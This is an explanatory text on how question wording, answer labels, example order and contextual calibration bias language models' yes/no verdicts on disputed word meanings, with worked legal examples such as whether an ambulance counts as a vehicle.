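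The measured biases also depend on how the question is reversed. In the main experiment, Huang reversed it by changing one word, "approve" to "oppose". In a follow-up on three configurations, the reversed question instead proposed the alternative course of action. Luna's verdict attachment then fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numbers. Huang could not distinguish either of the lower values from zero. Luna's answer-word pull went from negligible to −0.29.

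A tendency to affirm should also show up in ordinary yes/no questions, since "yes" affirms. Yet Luna's answer-word pull is near zero despite a verdict attachment of +0.42, so something would have to pull it towards the word "no" by about as much. But when Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, Luna showed practically no preference between the words (+0.02), while its verdict attachment was still +0.36. The attachment may arise mainly when a model has to translate its answer into a label. In that case it would matter a good deal for lettered questions and much less for a plain "yes or no".

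### The pulls decide close cases

Huang found that the form of the question mattered most when a model was close to undecided. Its verdicts on the two members of a flip pair then differed, usually in the same direction. When the model clearly favoured one course, it gave the same verdict on both and b was small.

A simple formula describes this. Let θ be the model's stance on a dilemma, from −1 to +1, which Huang estimated separately from ratings on numerical scales. Then

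p(±) = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here m is how far the question form shifts the stance, and s is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as θ changes. For Haiku's answer-word pull, Huang estimates m at −0.42 and s at 0.38. On a dilemma where Haiku is exactly undecided (θ = 0), the formula gives a probability of 0.25 for endorsing the rule-breaking course when "yes" expresses it and 0.75 when "no" does. When θ is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.78 and 0.97, so the verdict stays the same.

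The more probable verdict changes exactly when θ lies between −0.42 and +0.42. For Haiku, seven of the 18 dilemmas fall in that range. A flip rate therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, because the same pull produces many flips among close cases and hardly any among easy ones.

The formula also describes the constant response bias from the first section, in different notation. It adds m/s to the answer score of every question, regardless of the question's direction. For Haiku, m/s is about −1.1, which divides the odds of "yes" by about three.

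Most corrections estimate one shift and apply it to every question, so it matters whether the shift really is the same for all of them. Huang tested this by fixing predictions for Haiku on ten new dilemmas before looking at its yes/no answers. The average answer-word pull was −0.49, against a prediction of −0.44, and the average position pull was −0.32, against a prediction of −0.37. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of only 0.20 and 0.39, and the averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled. A constant shift therefore described Haiku's average behaviour quite well but was a weak guide to any single question.

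A small average pull can also be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash has a flip contrast close to zero, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were near its point of indecision, so a pull had few chances to change its verdict. According to Huang's fit, its pull towards the word "no" is about as strong as Haiku's on the answer score. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had 17 close dilemmas and still showed almost no answer-word pull. This is better evidence of robustness, though the margin of error is wide enough to allow a moderate pull in either direction.

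### From moral dilemmas to meaning questions

None of Huang's questions is about what a word means, so we should not assume that the pulls are the same size for questions like the one about landscaping. Even among moral questions, rewording the reversed question changed their sizes. "Approve" and "oppose" are also imperfect opposites. A person with no firm opinion might say no to both, which the calculation would count as a pull towards "no". This is less likely with "covered" and "not covered", because one of them has to be true.

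The reasoning behind the design does carry over to questions about meaning, since it needs only a case and two opposite questions. The mechanism doesn't depend on morality either, because a word or a position can sway any answer that the model's reading of the case leaves open.

The finding about close cases probably matters even more for meaning questions. People usually ask about, and go to court over, cases where competent speakers disagree, such as whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, rather than clear cases such as planting a hedge. If models are undecided about roughly the same cases as people, the biases will do most damage on the questions users are most likely to ask. This is a conjecture, and models may be confident where people are split. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage in the case of the sculptor's bathtub, while only 17 percent of the survey's respondents did.

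The test cases therefore have to be about as hard as the real ones. A model could have a flip rate near zero on a hundred easy questions about ordinary words even if its answer about the trampoline depends entirely on the printed order.

### Leaning towards yes, leaning towards no

Claims about whether language models lean toward yes or no have changed over the years. In an early dispute about grammar questions, Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked several OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatically correct, and reported that the models said yes too often and answered inconsistently. Hu and colleagues (2024) replied that asking the models was the wrong test. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found that these comparisons agreed well with human judgments.

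The two groups measured different things. A yes/no answer reflects both a model's sensitivity to grammar and any response bias, whereas comparing two sentences doesn't involve a "yes" or "no". A model can therefore rank sentences correctly and still call too many of them grammatical. But a comparison only shows which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability, and someone who asks whether a trampoline counts as landscaping needs an answer about a single case.

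Later studies often found the opposite bias, toward "no". According to Huang's summary, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that models gave the same answer to opposite moral questions far more often than people do. Huang tested Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Luna on question pairs in the style of that study, and all three answered "no" to both questions more often than "yes" to both.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. In English, the models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In German and Polish there was no clear pattern. The result is relevant to questions about meaning because, according to a later summary, the tasks involved classifying legal texts. It also conflicts with the insurance study, where the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama mostly answered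 "yes" when asked whether it agreed that John was not covered. So neither tendency can be a general property of language models.

### A meaning task with an answer key

The closest evidence on questions about meaning comes from Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026). In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, they tested whether models understand what follows from words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir is probably going to be at a party, he might be there, but if he only might be there, it doesn't follow that he probably will be. These answers depend on what the words mean, and most are beyond dispute, unlike the answer about landscaping. Hasan and colleagues generated 14,320 such questions and put them to 29 models, with reasoning switched off or turned down where possible.

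Hasan and colleagues measured a model's leaning toward "yes" as its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" minus its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no". Negating a question reverses its correct answer, so both groups contain valid and invalid inferences. The benchmark has more valid inferences, but the two kinds count equally in each accuracy. A model that accepted every inference would therefore score zero, and one that always said yes would score +1. They call the lower of the two accuracies the *competence floor*, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

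The smallest Qwen 3 model shows why both figures are useful. Its overall accuracy was 55 percent, slightly better than guessing, but it got 94 percent of the "yes" questions right and under 10 percent of the "no" questions, a leaning of +0.84. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Two of the inference patterns rest on assumptions that a competent speaker could reject, and leaving them out did not change that count.

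The leanings ranged from −0.66 to +0.84, with 15 models leaning towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Larger models tended to lean less in three of the four families that came in several sizes, but in the DeepSeek-R1 family the largest model leaned more than the smallest. On the two hardest inference patterns, the models split almost evenly between leaning towards "yes" and "no". Hasan and colleagues conclude that a model's own bias mostly determined its answer on these patterns, which fits Huang's finding about close cases. The biases were still present on easier patterns.

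Two models appear in both studies, and both answered the two kinds of question differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards "yes" on the probability words (+0.10) but towards "no" on the moral dilemmas, with an answer-word pull of −0.15 when thinking was off. GPT-5.4-mini leaned clearly towards "no" on the probability words (−0.34) but, without reasoning, showed almost no pull on the dilemmas. The prompts differed in many ways, so the subject matter may not be the cause. Still, a leaning measured on one kind of question may not hold for another.

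A measured bias may not hold for the same questions a few weeks later. Huang found that a measure of position pull in Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved between June and August 2026, from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's name and settings were unchanged. The contrast between approving and opposing stayed at −0.27.

Hasan and colleagues also found that the wording of a reversed question affects accuracy. "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?" should have the same answer, but Sonnet 4.6 got 79 percent of the first kind right and 18 percent of the second. A score that far below 50 percent can't come from guessing. Sonnet probably answered most of the second kind as though the "not" were absent, because "is it not correct" can sound like an invitation to agree, as in "isn't that right?"

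This can make a model appear to have a bias that it does not have. Suppose a model treats John as covered, and treats "is it not correct that John is covered?" as an invitation to agree. It answers "yes" to both that question and the plain one, meaning "covered" each time. Scoring the flip pair counts the second "yes" as "not covered", which gives the largest possible measured pull towards "yes". The negated form in the insurance study, "is John not covered", is probably safer, because its grammar resembles "is it not probable that ...?", on which the 29 models did about as well as on "is it false that ...?".

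## Balancing the examples and answer labels in the prompt

All the queries about John and his trampoline were given to the models without examples. In *few-shot prompting*, the user puts a few solved cases before the question. These examples often improve accuracy, but they can also introduce a response bias, because a model may favour the answer that appears most often among them or the one that comes last. The user controls both the mix of answers and their order, and can balance them before querying the model.

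### Majority-label and recency bias in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) identified both biases in GPT-3. They gave its 2.7-billion-parameter version four film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and had it label new reviews, half of them positive. When one label was more common among the examples, the model generally chose it far more often than the other. This is *majority-label bias*, and a single example can cause it. When the researchers added one example on a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0 to 25.9 percent. They attributed such drops to the model repeating the single example's answer.

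*Recency bias* is a preference for answers that appear near the end of the prompt. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, GPT-3 strongly preferred "Negative". After three positive reviews and one negative, it answered "Negative" almost 90 percent of the time, so the last example apparently outweighed the three before it. Depending on their order, the same four examples could produce 54.3 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing, or 93.4 percent.

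An example's influence on the model's answer did not always rise steadily with its position in the prompt. On a test of factual recall with four examples, GPT-3 repeated the answers of the first two about 8 percentage points too often, that of the third 14 points too often, and that of the fourth 16 points too often.

These biases typically shifted all the model's scores in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 favoured "Positive" so much that the best threshold for that answer was a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5. On the answer-score scale, that is a shift of ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75. With that threshold, the model classified 94 percent of the reviews correctly, so it could already tell good reviews from bad ones. Zhao and colleagues then estimated such shifts by replacing the review with "N/A".

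### The same biases in later models

Tests on later models mostly find a weaker majority-label bias. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested Llama-2 and Mistral models on 197 tasks with two possible answers, varying how many of the eight examples in the prompt had each answer. A six-to-two split was hardly worse than four to four, and the bias grew noticeably only when one answer had a single example or none. Zhao and colleagues' prompt with three positive reviews and one negative also had a single example of one answer, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

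*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of language models, repeats the film-review test with four examples and finds smaller effects in larger and instruction-tuned models. However, *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) cites work in which robustness to lopsided examples varied widely between models and tasks. A user can check a model by changing the share of "yes" examples in the prompt and recording the share of "yes" answers over a fixed set of questions. *BiasICL* (2025) applies this measure to models that classify images. The measure does not need an answer key, so it also works for questions about meaning.

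Recency bias may persist in newer models even when it cancels out on average. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied the *attention heads* of small open models. These components carry information from one place in the text to another. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that look up the examples' labels favour recent ones, and about two dozen others push against the label the model has just seen. When Gao and Gao switched off the opposing heads, the model preferred whichever label came last.

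With all the heads working, shuffling twelve examples did not change the model's average margin in favour of the correct label, measured on the same scale as the answer score. But on half of the prompts, shuffling moved the margin by more than 1, which multiplies or divides the odds by at least 2.7. Someone asking about one disputed word therefore can't rely on the average.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of reordering examples with that of replacing them. They tested 15 models, including Gemma-3 27B and GPT-5 nano, on classification, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 percentage points when they changed the order and 2.25 when they changed the examples. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered more than the choice of examples (2.34 against 1.98). These standard deviations can't be compared directly with GPT-3's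 swing of 39 points, which is a range. Accuracy also stays the same when as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so it can understate the effect of a change.

Li and colleagues could usually find a good order for the examples by trying a few dozen on about 250 questions with known answers. Questions about disputed meanings seldom have known answers, and a good order for one of their datasets did no better than a random one on another. Trying orders until the verdict looks right would be another kind of prompt shopping. It is safer to fix several balanced orders in advance and average the results.

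### Four examples for "vehicle"

Suppose a park ordinance bans vehicles, and a user asks a model whether an ambulance counts as one. This is a standard example of a dispute about legal meaning, which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) also uses. To avoid biasing the model towards "yes" or "no", the prompt should include clear examples of both answers, such as a private car and a bus for "yes" and a picnic table and a kite for "no".

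The best way to check whether a case is clear is to ask other people. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) surveyed people about the 138 insurance scenarios. They had written a third of the scenarios to be plainly covered and a third to be plainly not covered. Respondents said "yes" 89 percent of the time in the first group, but "no" only 72 percent of the time in the second. On the scenarios meant to be controversial, respondents overestimated agreement with their own answers by an average of 15 percentage points.

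The prompt should include at least two examples for each answer. In Gao and Gao's experiments with arbitrary labels, models gave the right label about 20 percent of the time with one example per category, 60 to 80 percent with two and 96 percent with six. These models have a signal for whether any label has occurred twice, and they use the examples much less when none has. Repetition may matter less for familiar labels such as "yes" and "no".

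Two "yes" and two "no" examples can appear in six label orders. To see which orders cancel recency bias, suppose that each example pulls the answer score towards its own label, and that the pulls add up. The table gives the total pull for each order under two invented patterns of recency. In one, the pull rises evenly across the four positions (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). In the other, the last example dominates (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5).

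| Label order | Total pull, even rise | Total pull, last example dominates |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| yes, no, yes, no | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| yes, no, no, yes | 0 | +0.4 |
| no, yes, yes, no | 0 | −0.4 |
| no, yes, no, yes | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| no, no, yes, yes | +0.4 | +0.4 |

No single order cancels the pull under both patterns. "Yes, no, no, yes" works only if the pull rises evenly from one position to the next, and GPT-3's response to three positive reviews and one negative looks more like the other pattern. A pair of opposite orders, such as "yes, no, no, yes" and "no, yes, yes, no", cancels the pull under any pattern, because each position holds "yes" once and "no" once.

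The individual examples need balancing too, since a car in last place may influence the answer differently from a bus. Four orders are enough to put every example in every position once:

1. car (yes), picnic table (no), kite (no), bus (yes)
2. picnic table (no), car (yes), bus (yes), kite (no)
3. bus (yes), kite (no), picnic table (no), car (yes)
4. kite (no), bus (yes), car (yes), picnic table (no)

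If the model's score for the ambulance would be +0.15 without recency bias, and the last example dominates as in the table, the four prompts give +0.55, −0.25, +0.55 and −0.25. A user who tried only the second order would conclude that an ambulance is not a vehicle, but the average of all four scores is +0.15. In practice, the effects of the examples may not cancel exactly, and averaging will then reduce the bias without removing all of it.

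A prompt with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples does not require the model to answer "yes" and "no" equally often. If the user then asks whether each of twenty kinds of lorry is a vehicle, the model can still answer "yes" every time.

### Examples also teach a boundary

The examples show the model which cases belong together as well as how often each answer occurs. Gao and Gao found that the models they studied store each label with the category of the sentence before it, then match the new sentence to a stored category. Their categories were simple, such as animals and food. With "vehicle", though, the same examples may fit several categories, and the model could use any of them.

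Suppose the user replaces the picnic table and the kite with a stretcher and a first-aid kit. Both are clearly not vehicles, so the labels are still balanced. But while the ambulance has an engine and wheels like the car and the bus, it is used in medical emergencies like both "no" examples. The model might now answer "no" in all four orders, and averaging over them would not reveal the problem.

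No one appears to have run this particular test, but Reif and Schwartz show that the choice of examples can matter a great deal. They gave models five different sets of eight examples for each task and measured how unevenly accuracy was spread across the possible answers. Their measure, the *relative standard deviation*, is the standard deviation of the accuracies for the different answers divided by the overall accuracy. With two answers and equally many test cases of each, it comes to

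relative standard deviation = |a − b| / (a + b)

where a is the accuracy on cases whose right answer is "yes" and b the accuracy on cases whose right answer is "no". Zero means the model does equally well on both. A model that gets 84 percent of the "yes" cases and 36 percent of the "no" cases right has a value of 0.4.

For the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama-2, the average was 0.69. Picking the least biased of the five sets for each task lowered it to 0.35, and picking the most biased raised it to 1.10. Some of this difference may come from the sets' label balance and order, not only from the boundary the examples suggest.

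For a meaning question, a reasonable precaution is to have someone else choose a second set of clear cases and repeat the whole procedure. If the verdict on the ambulance changes, the verdict depends on the examples, and the user should report that instead of choosing between the sets. Otherwise, each side in a legal dispute could submit balanced examples that favour its own reading.

Borderline cases make poor examples in a yes/no prompt because each example must be labelled "yes" or "no". Labelling a bicycle "yes" would steer the model toward a broad reading of the ordinance, and the parties often disagree about how broadly to read it.

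### Bias that remains with examples

Waldon and colleagues avoided that difficulty by labelling their examples with the share of people who had said "yes". They asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, how many of 100 English speakers would consider each insurance claim covered. The answer given in each example was the survey result, rounded to the nearest ten and written as a word, such as "sixty". Without examples, the model answered "ninety" 64 percent of the time and "eighty" 34 percent of the time, regardless of the scenario.

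The researchers then added nine examples to the prompt, three each from the scenarios they had written as covered, controversial and not covered. Over 15 runs with different examples, the share of "ninety" fell to 35 percent. The predictions also followed the survey more closely, explaining 33 percent of the variation between scenarios instead of 19 percent. But "eighty", "ninety" and "everyone" still made up 71 percent of the answers. In one scenario, a man loses power in a lightning storm, drops a candle and sets fire to his roof. Only 3 percent of respondents thought his policy covered this as storm damage, but the model's most common prediction was still "ninety".

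This is the most direct evidence that examples reduce answer bias on questions about meaning, but it comes from one old model, and the labels were percentages rather than yes or no. The study also doesn't separate the effect of a wider range of labels from the effect of what the examples taught the model about reading policies.

Reif and Schwartz found a similar partial improvement across 279 classification tasks and ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. With two examples or none, the relative standard deviation was 0.6 or more, and around 0.9 for base models. Eight examples reduced it to around 0.4, and sixteen helped little further. Instruction tuning made accuracy more even, but it often made the answers' average probabilities less equal. Accuracy can be uneven without response bias if cases with one answer are harder, but a gap this large over so many tasks is hard to explain that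 way.

The same examples can also leave different models with opposite biases. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tests whether models can recognize expressions such as "take a walk", in which the verb adds little meaning. Adding examples to the prompt largely stopped models from always answering "no". GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 reached 84 to 86 percent accuracy, but Qwen still missed many of these expressions. Llama 3.1 8B made the opposite error, finding them in phrases that didn't contain any.

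### Letters instead of "yes" and "no"

Balancing the examples does not remove a model's bias towards particular answer words. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 equally common topics without examples, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose labels more often if they were common words on the web (a correlation of 0.67). Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B removes any bias towards those two words.

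Replacing the answer labels with arbitrary words can also weaken the model's response to the case. Gao and Gao labelled the same examples with the categories' own names, such as "animal" and "food", then with those names swapped, and then with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Qwen3-4B favoured the correct label by 5.40 on average with the proper names, but by only 0.35 with the names swapped. Half the sum of these two margins, about 2.9, comes from following the examples, and half the difference, about 2.5, comes from the meaning of the label words. With arbitrary labels, which had no meaning to follow, the margin was only about 1.6.

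The smaller the margin, the more easily any remaining bias can reverse the answer. Printing the verdict next to each letter ("A. It is a vehicle. B. It is not a vehicle.") should preserve more of the meaning than bare letters do, though Gao and Gao did not test this.

Letters also bring their own biases, towards a particular letter or the option listed first. Huang found that some models affirmed more often when they had to answer with a letter. Reif and Schwartz mostly found less bias on 18 tasks with interchangeable labels, such as A and B or 1 and 2, than on their tasks overall, especially with few or no examples. With eight or more examples, however, instruction-tuned models were often more biased on these tasks.

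The results for meaning questions are not encouraging. When Purushothama and colleagues printed the verdict next to each letter, they got a minority verdict for 39 percent of their pairs of model and scenario with "covered" as option A, and for 24 percent with the options swapped. So swapping the options changed at least 15 percent of the verdicts.

Anyone who uses letters therefore has to balance them as well. Each letter should stand for "vehicle" in half the prompts, and for each meaning it should be listed first half the time. The labels on the examples have to change to match the letters' meanings. This gives four versions of the ambulance question, which combine with the four orders of the examples to make sixteen prompts.

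## Calibration with content-free inputs

Balancing the examples and labels cancels known biases, but it takes many prompts and misses any bias the user hasn't thought of. Another approach is to measure a prompt's whole bias at once and remove it from the answer. Zhao and colleagues proposed a method for this, called *contextual calibration*, in the paper that described majority-label and recency bias. The user asks the question without its content and treats any preference between the answers as bias.

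The filler that replaces the content is called a *content-free input*. In one test, GPT-3 was given a negative film review and a positive one, both labeled, and then had to label "N/A". Since "N/A" is neither good nor bad, an unbiased model should give "Positive" a probability of 50 percent, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8 percent. Other examples, or the same two in reverse order, would give a different figure.

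### The procedure

For a yes/no question, the method has five steps.

1. Write the prompt as usual, with its instructions, examples, printed answers and cue, but put "N/A" where the question's content would stand.
2. Read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the first token, and rescale them so that they add up to one.
3. Repeat this with an empty string and with the word "MASK" in square brackets, which some older models use to mark a hidden word. Average the three results.
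4. Ask the real question, and read and rescale its probabilities in the same way.
5. Divide each answer's probability by its average from step 3, and choose the answer with the larger result.

Suppose a user asks "Is a skateboard a vehicle?" about the park ordinance, and the model gives "yes" 0.42 and "no" 0.58. With the three fillers in place of "a skateboard", it gives "yes" 0.20, 0.45 and 0.25. The average is 0.30, which leaves 0.70 for "no". The divisions are then

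yes: 0.42 / 0.30 = 1.40

no: 0.58 / 0.70 = 0.83

"Yes" now has the larger value, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes" and the skateboard counts as a vehicle. Rescaling the two values so that they add up to one gives "yes" a calibrated probability of 1.40 / 2.23, or about 0.63.

Zhao and colleagues write the same calculation with matrices, which also covers tasks with more than two answers:

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

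p lists the answers' probabilities on the real question, and p_cf lists their averages on the fillers. W is a matrix with 1/0.30 and 1/0.70 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying p by W divides each probability by its filler average. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each result and divides by the total. For the skateboard, this gives 0.64 instead of 0.63, which doesn't change the answer.

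The softmax can distort probabilities even when there is no bias to correct. If the content-free inputs give each answer a probability of exactly 0.50, a "yes" probability of 0.90 becomes 0.83. The verdict doesn't change, because the more probable answer remains more probable.

Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the filler probabilities instead of dividing by them. With two rescaled answers, this never changes the verdict. The skateboard gets 0.42 − 0.30 = +0.12 for "yes" and 0.58 − 0.70 = −0.12 for "no". The two methods can disagree if the user skips the rescaling, because subtraction then depends on how much probability went to tokens other than "yes" and "no".

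### Gains on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues reported that average accuracy improved by up to 30.0 percentage points, and a few individual results in their tables show larger gains. The selected results below show how much the effect varied.

| Task | Model | Examples in prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, 14 answers | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
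| Topic, 14 answers | GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 1 | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 8 | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | GPT-3, 175 billion | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Does a passage imply a statement, true or false | GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 8 | 49.2% | 54.8% |
| Does a passage imply a statement, true or false | GPT-3, 175 billion | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |
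| The same, with "neither" as a third answer | GPT-2 | 0 | 44.6% | 17.9% |

In the second row, the single example lowered accuracy without calibration but raised it from 38.7 to 61.6 percent with calibration, so the model had learned something from the example that the bias obscured.

Zhao and colleagues also wrote the film-review prompt in 15 formats. Some asked whether the review was positive, and others asked what the critics had thought. Calibration raised the average and lowest accuracy across the formats and narrowed the spread between them. They concluded that calibration reduces the need to search for a good wording but doesn't remove it.

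The true/false task is the closest of these to a question about meaning, and its accuracy improved the least. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy changed by between -0.7 and +1.7 points, depending on the number of examples. The smaller model gained up to 10.5 points but never got above 55 percent, and guessing would get about half the answers right.

These results come from 2020-era models, and later tests have been less favourable. Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all across their 279 tasks, and that it made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. They suspect that a prompt containing "N/A" is too unlike the careful, natural inputs these models saw during instruction tuning, so their answers to it are a poor guide to their usual behaviour. Hasan and colleagues, who found that the recent models they tested leaned strongly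 towards "yes" or "no", are more hopeful. They think the earlier literature suggests that calibration can often remove such leanings.

### Why calibration only moves a threshold

With two answers, the whole procedure reduces to one comparison. Let c(yes) and c(no) be the averages from the fillers. The calibrated answer is "yes" when

p(yes) / c(yes) > p(no) / c(no)

Rearranging this gives

p(yes) / p(no) > c(yes) / c(no)

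and taking logarithms of both sides gives

answer score on the real question > answer score on the filler

Calibration therefore moves the threshold for "yes" from zero to the filler's score, which in the example is ln(0.30 / 0.70), or −0.85. The skateboard's score of −0.32 is below zero but above −0.85, so its answer changes from "no" to "yes". Because p(yes) and p(no) add up to one, the new threshold is equivalent to answering "yes" whenever p(yes) is above 0.30 instead of 0.50.

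The next table applies this threshold to six cases with invented probabilities.

| Case | p(yes) | Calibrated p(yes) | Vehicle before | Vehicle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.95 | 0.98 | yes | yes |
| Mobility scooter | 0.61 | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| Skateboard | 0.42 | 0.63 | no | yes |
| Roller skates | 0.33 | 0.53 | no | yes |
| Pram | 0.24 | 0.42 | no | no |
| Picnic table | 0.03 | 0.07 | no | no |

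A *threshold shift* does not change the order of the cases. If the model ranked the roller skates above the pram as vehicles, they stay above it. The shift can change only the verdicts on cases between the old threshold and the new one, and it changes all of them in the same direction. A user who thinks that skateboards are vehicles and roller skates are not could get both verdicts by moving the threshold to between 0.33 and 0.42, but calibrating on the fillers would put it there only by luck.

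*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) estimates the bias differently but arrives at the same kind of threshold. According to the paper, this works as long as the model ranks most of the true "yes" cases above most of the true "no" cases, even if its probabilities are inaccurate. This may be why calibration helped so much on film reviews and so little on the true/false task. The small GPT-3 already ranked the reviews well, but it may have had no useful ranking on the true/false task.

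If a model ranks the cases backwards, moving the threshold barely helps. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a model that is systematically wrong. Shifting the threshold raises its accuracy only to 50 percent, no better than guessing, while a method that can also reverse the ranking reaches 80 percent. But that method must learn from cases with known answers, which are rare for disputed questions about meaning. Some question forms may produce a backwards ranking, such as the "is it not correct that ...?" questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly got wrong.

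Each question form has its own fillers and its own threshold, so calibration can make the answers to two forms consistent. The trampoline model's two contradictory "no" answers scored −0.32 (plain question) and −0.20 (negated question). If the filler scored −0.26 on both forms, the calibrated scores would be −0.06 and +0.06. The model would then answer "no" to "is John covered?" and "yes" to "is John not covered?", which both mean that he isn't covered.

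The estimate must be very accurate to remove the contradiction. If the filler scores the same on both forms, that score must lie between −0.32 and −0.20. At −0.15 the model still answers "no" to both forms, and at −0.35 it answers "yes" to both. The range is narrower for closer cases, which cause most of the flips.

### Choosing the filler

The fillers in the skateboard example gave different thresholds. "N/A" alone would have set the threshold at 0.20 and the mask marker alone at 0.25, so the skateboard would have counted as a vehicle with either. The empty string alone would have set it at 0.45, above the skateboard's 0.42, and the answer would have stayed "no".

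Zhao and colleagues compared nine fillers or combinations of fillers on film reviews, with one example in the prompt. All nine improved on the uncalibrated accuracy of 66.5 percent, but the gains varied widely. The word "the" raised accuracy to 69.1 percent, "N/A" to 74.2, a string of random letters to 79.3 and the phrase "the man." to 79.4. The average of their three standard fillers gave 79.0. On a news task with four topics, "the man." did worse than "N/A", and the three-filler average did best.

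A user who has an answer key can pick the filler that works best. Without a key, choosing a filler after seeing the verdict is prompt shopping again, so the user should choose the fillers beforehand.

### Choosing what to blank

A prompt about a film review has one obvious part to replace with filler, but a question about meaning has at least two, the case and the term. The table uses invented filler probabilities to show how the choice of which part to replace affects the skateboard's score, which is 0.42 before correction.

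| What the user blanks | Filler question | p(yes) for the filler | Calibrated p(yes) for the skateboard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case | Is N/A a vehicle? | 0.30 | 0.63 | vehicle |
| The term | Is a skateboard N/A? | 0.40 | 0.52 | vehicle |
| Both | Is N/A N/A? | 0.60 | 0.33 | not a vehicle |
| The whole question | N/A | 0.48 | 0.44 | not a vehicle |

Blanking out the case gives a single correction that applies to every case under the same term. It removes any general tendency to answer "no" to questions about vehicles, along with bias from the answer words, their order and the examples. Zhao and colleagues did something similar on their factual-recall task, replacing only the subject and giving the model "N/A was born in" to complete.

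Blanking the term gives each case its own correction, so a skateboard and a bus no longer have the same threshold. Blanking both the case and the term gives one correction for all cases and terms, but "Is N/A N/A?" is close to asking whether a thing is itself, so a model may well answer "yes". Blanking the whole question fits the definition of response bias best, because it leaves only the parts that carry no content, but the result is also the least like a real question. *RBCorr* (2026) describes this version for yes/no questions, with "N/A" as an extra question after the solved examples.

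The insurance scenarios add a third part, the story of what happened. If the user replaces only the story with "N/A", the model has to judge whether John is covered for an unspecified event. If the user blanks the policy as well, the model has no basis for judging coverage. Neither choice is clearly right, so it makes sense to compute the correction in two or three ways and trust the calibrated verdict only if it is the same each time.

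### When "no" is a reasonable answer to the filler

Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased model would give both answers equal probability when the input is a filler. That is plausible for "positive" and "negative", but doubtful for "Is N/A a vehicle?". "N/A" is not the name of a vehicle, and most things are not vehicles, so a careful, unbiased reader could reasonably answer "no". The 0.70 for "no" on the filler may therefore be partly response bias and partly a correct reading of the question.

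Contextual calibration overcorrects when the filler's score reflects more than bias. Suppose that −0.20 of the filler's score of −0.85 comes from a bias towards the word "no", and the remaining −0.65 comes from the model correctly classifying "N/A" as not a vehicle. Removing only the bias would raise the skateboard's score from −0.32 to −0.12, and the verdict would stay "not a vehicle". Contextual calibration removes the whole −0.85, which raises the score to about +0.5 and changes the verdict to "vehicle". After this correction, a model that classifies the filler correctly would apply every term too broadly.

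No published study seems to have tested this argument on questions like the skateboard one. The nearest evidence comes from *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023), which applied contextual calibration to two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 with one solved example per answer. Three of its tasks are relevant here.

| Task | Smaller model, before and after | Larger model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
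| Yes/no questions about a passage | 84.0% → 87.1% | 90.0% → 90.2% |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences | 50.7% → 50.6% | 51.4% → 55.6% |
| Does a sentence answer a given question | 81.2% → 56.9% | 64.7% → 69.7% |

The smaller model's loss of 24 points on the last task shows how badly a filler can misplace the threshold. Calibration can't change how the model ranks the cases, so the whole loss came from the new threshold. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when both the question and the sentence are "N/A", the model may judge that the sentence answers the question because the two are identical. They expect the same problem in tasks on paraphrases and word meanings, which also involve comparing two pieces of text.

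Their explanation does not quite fit the direction of the error. If the model assigned a high probability to "N/A" being an answer to "N/A", dividing by that probability should have pushed its later answers away from "it does answer the question". Zhou and colleagues report that the calibrated answers leaned towards it instead. Calibration clearly lowered accuracy, but the cause is less certain.

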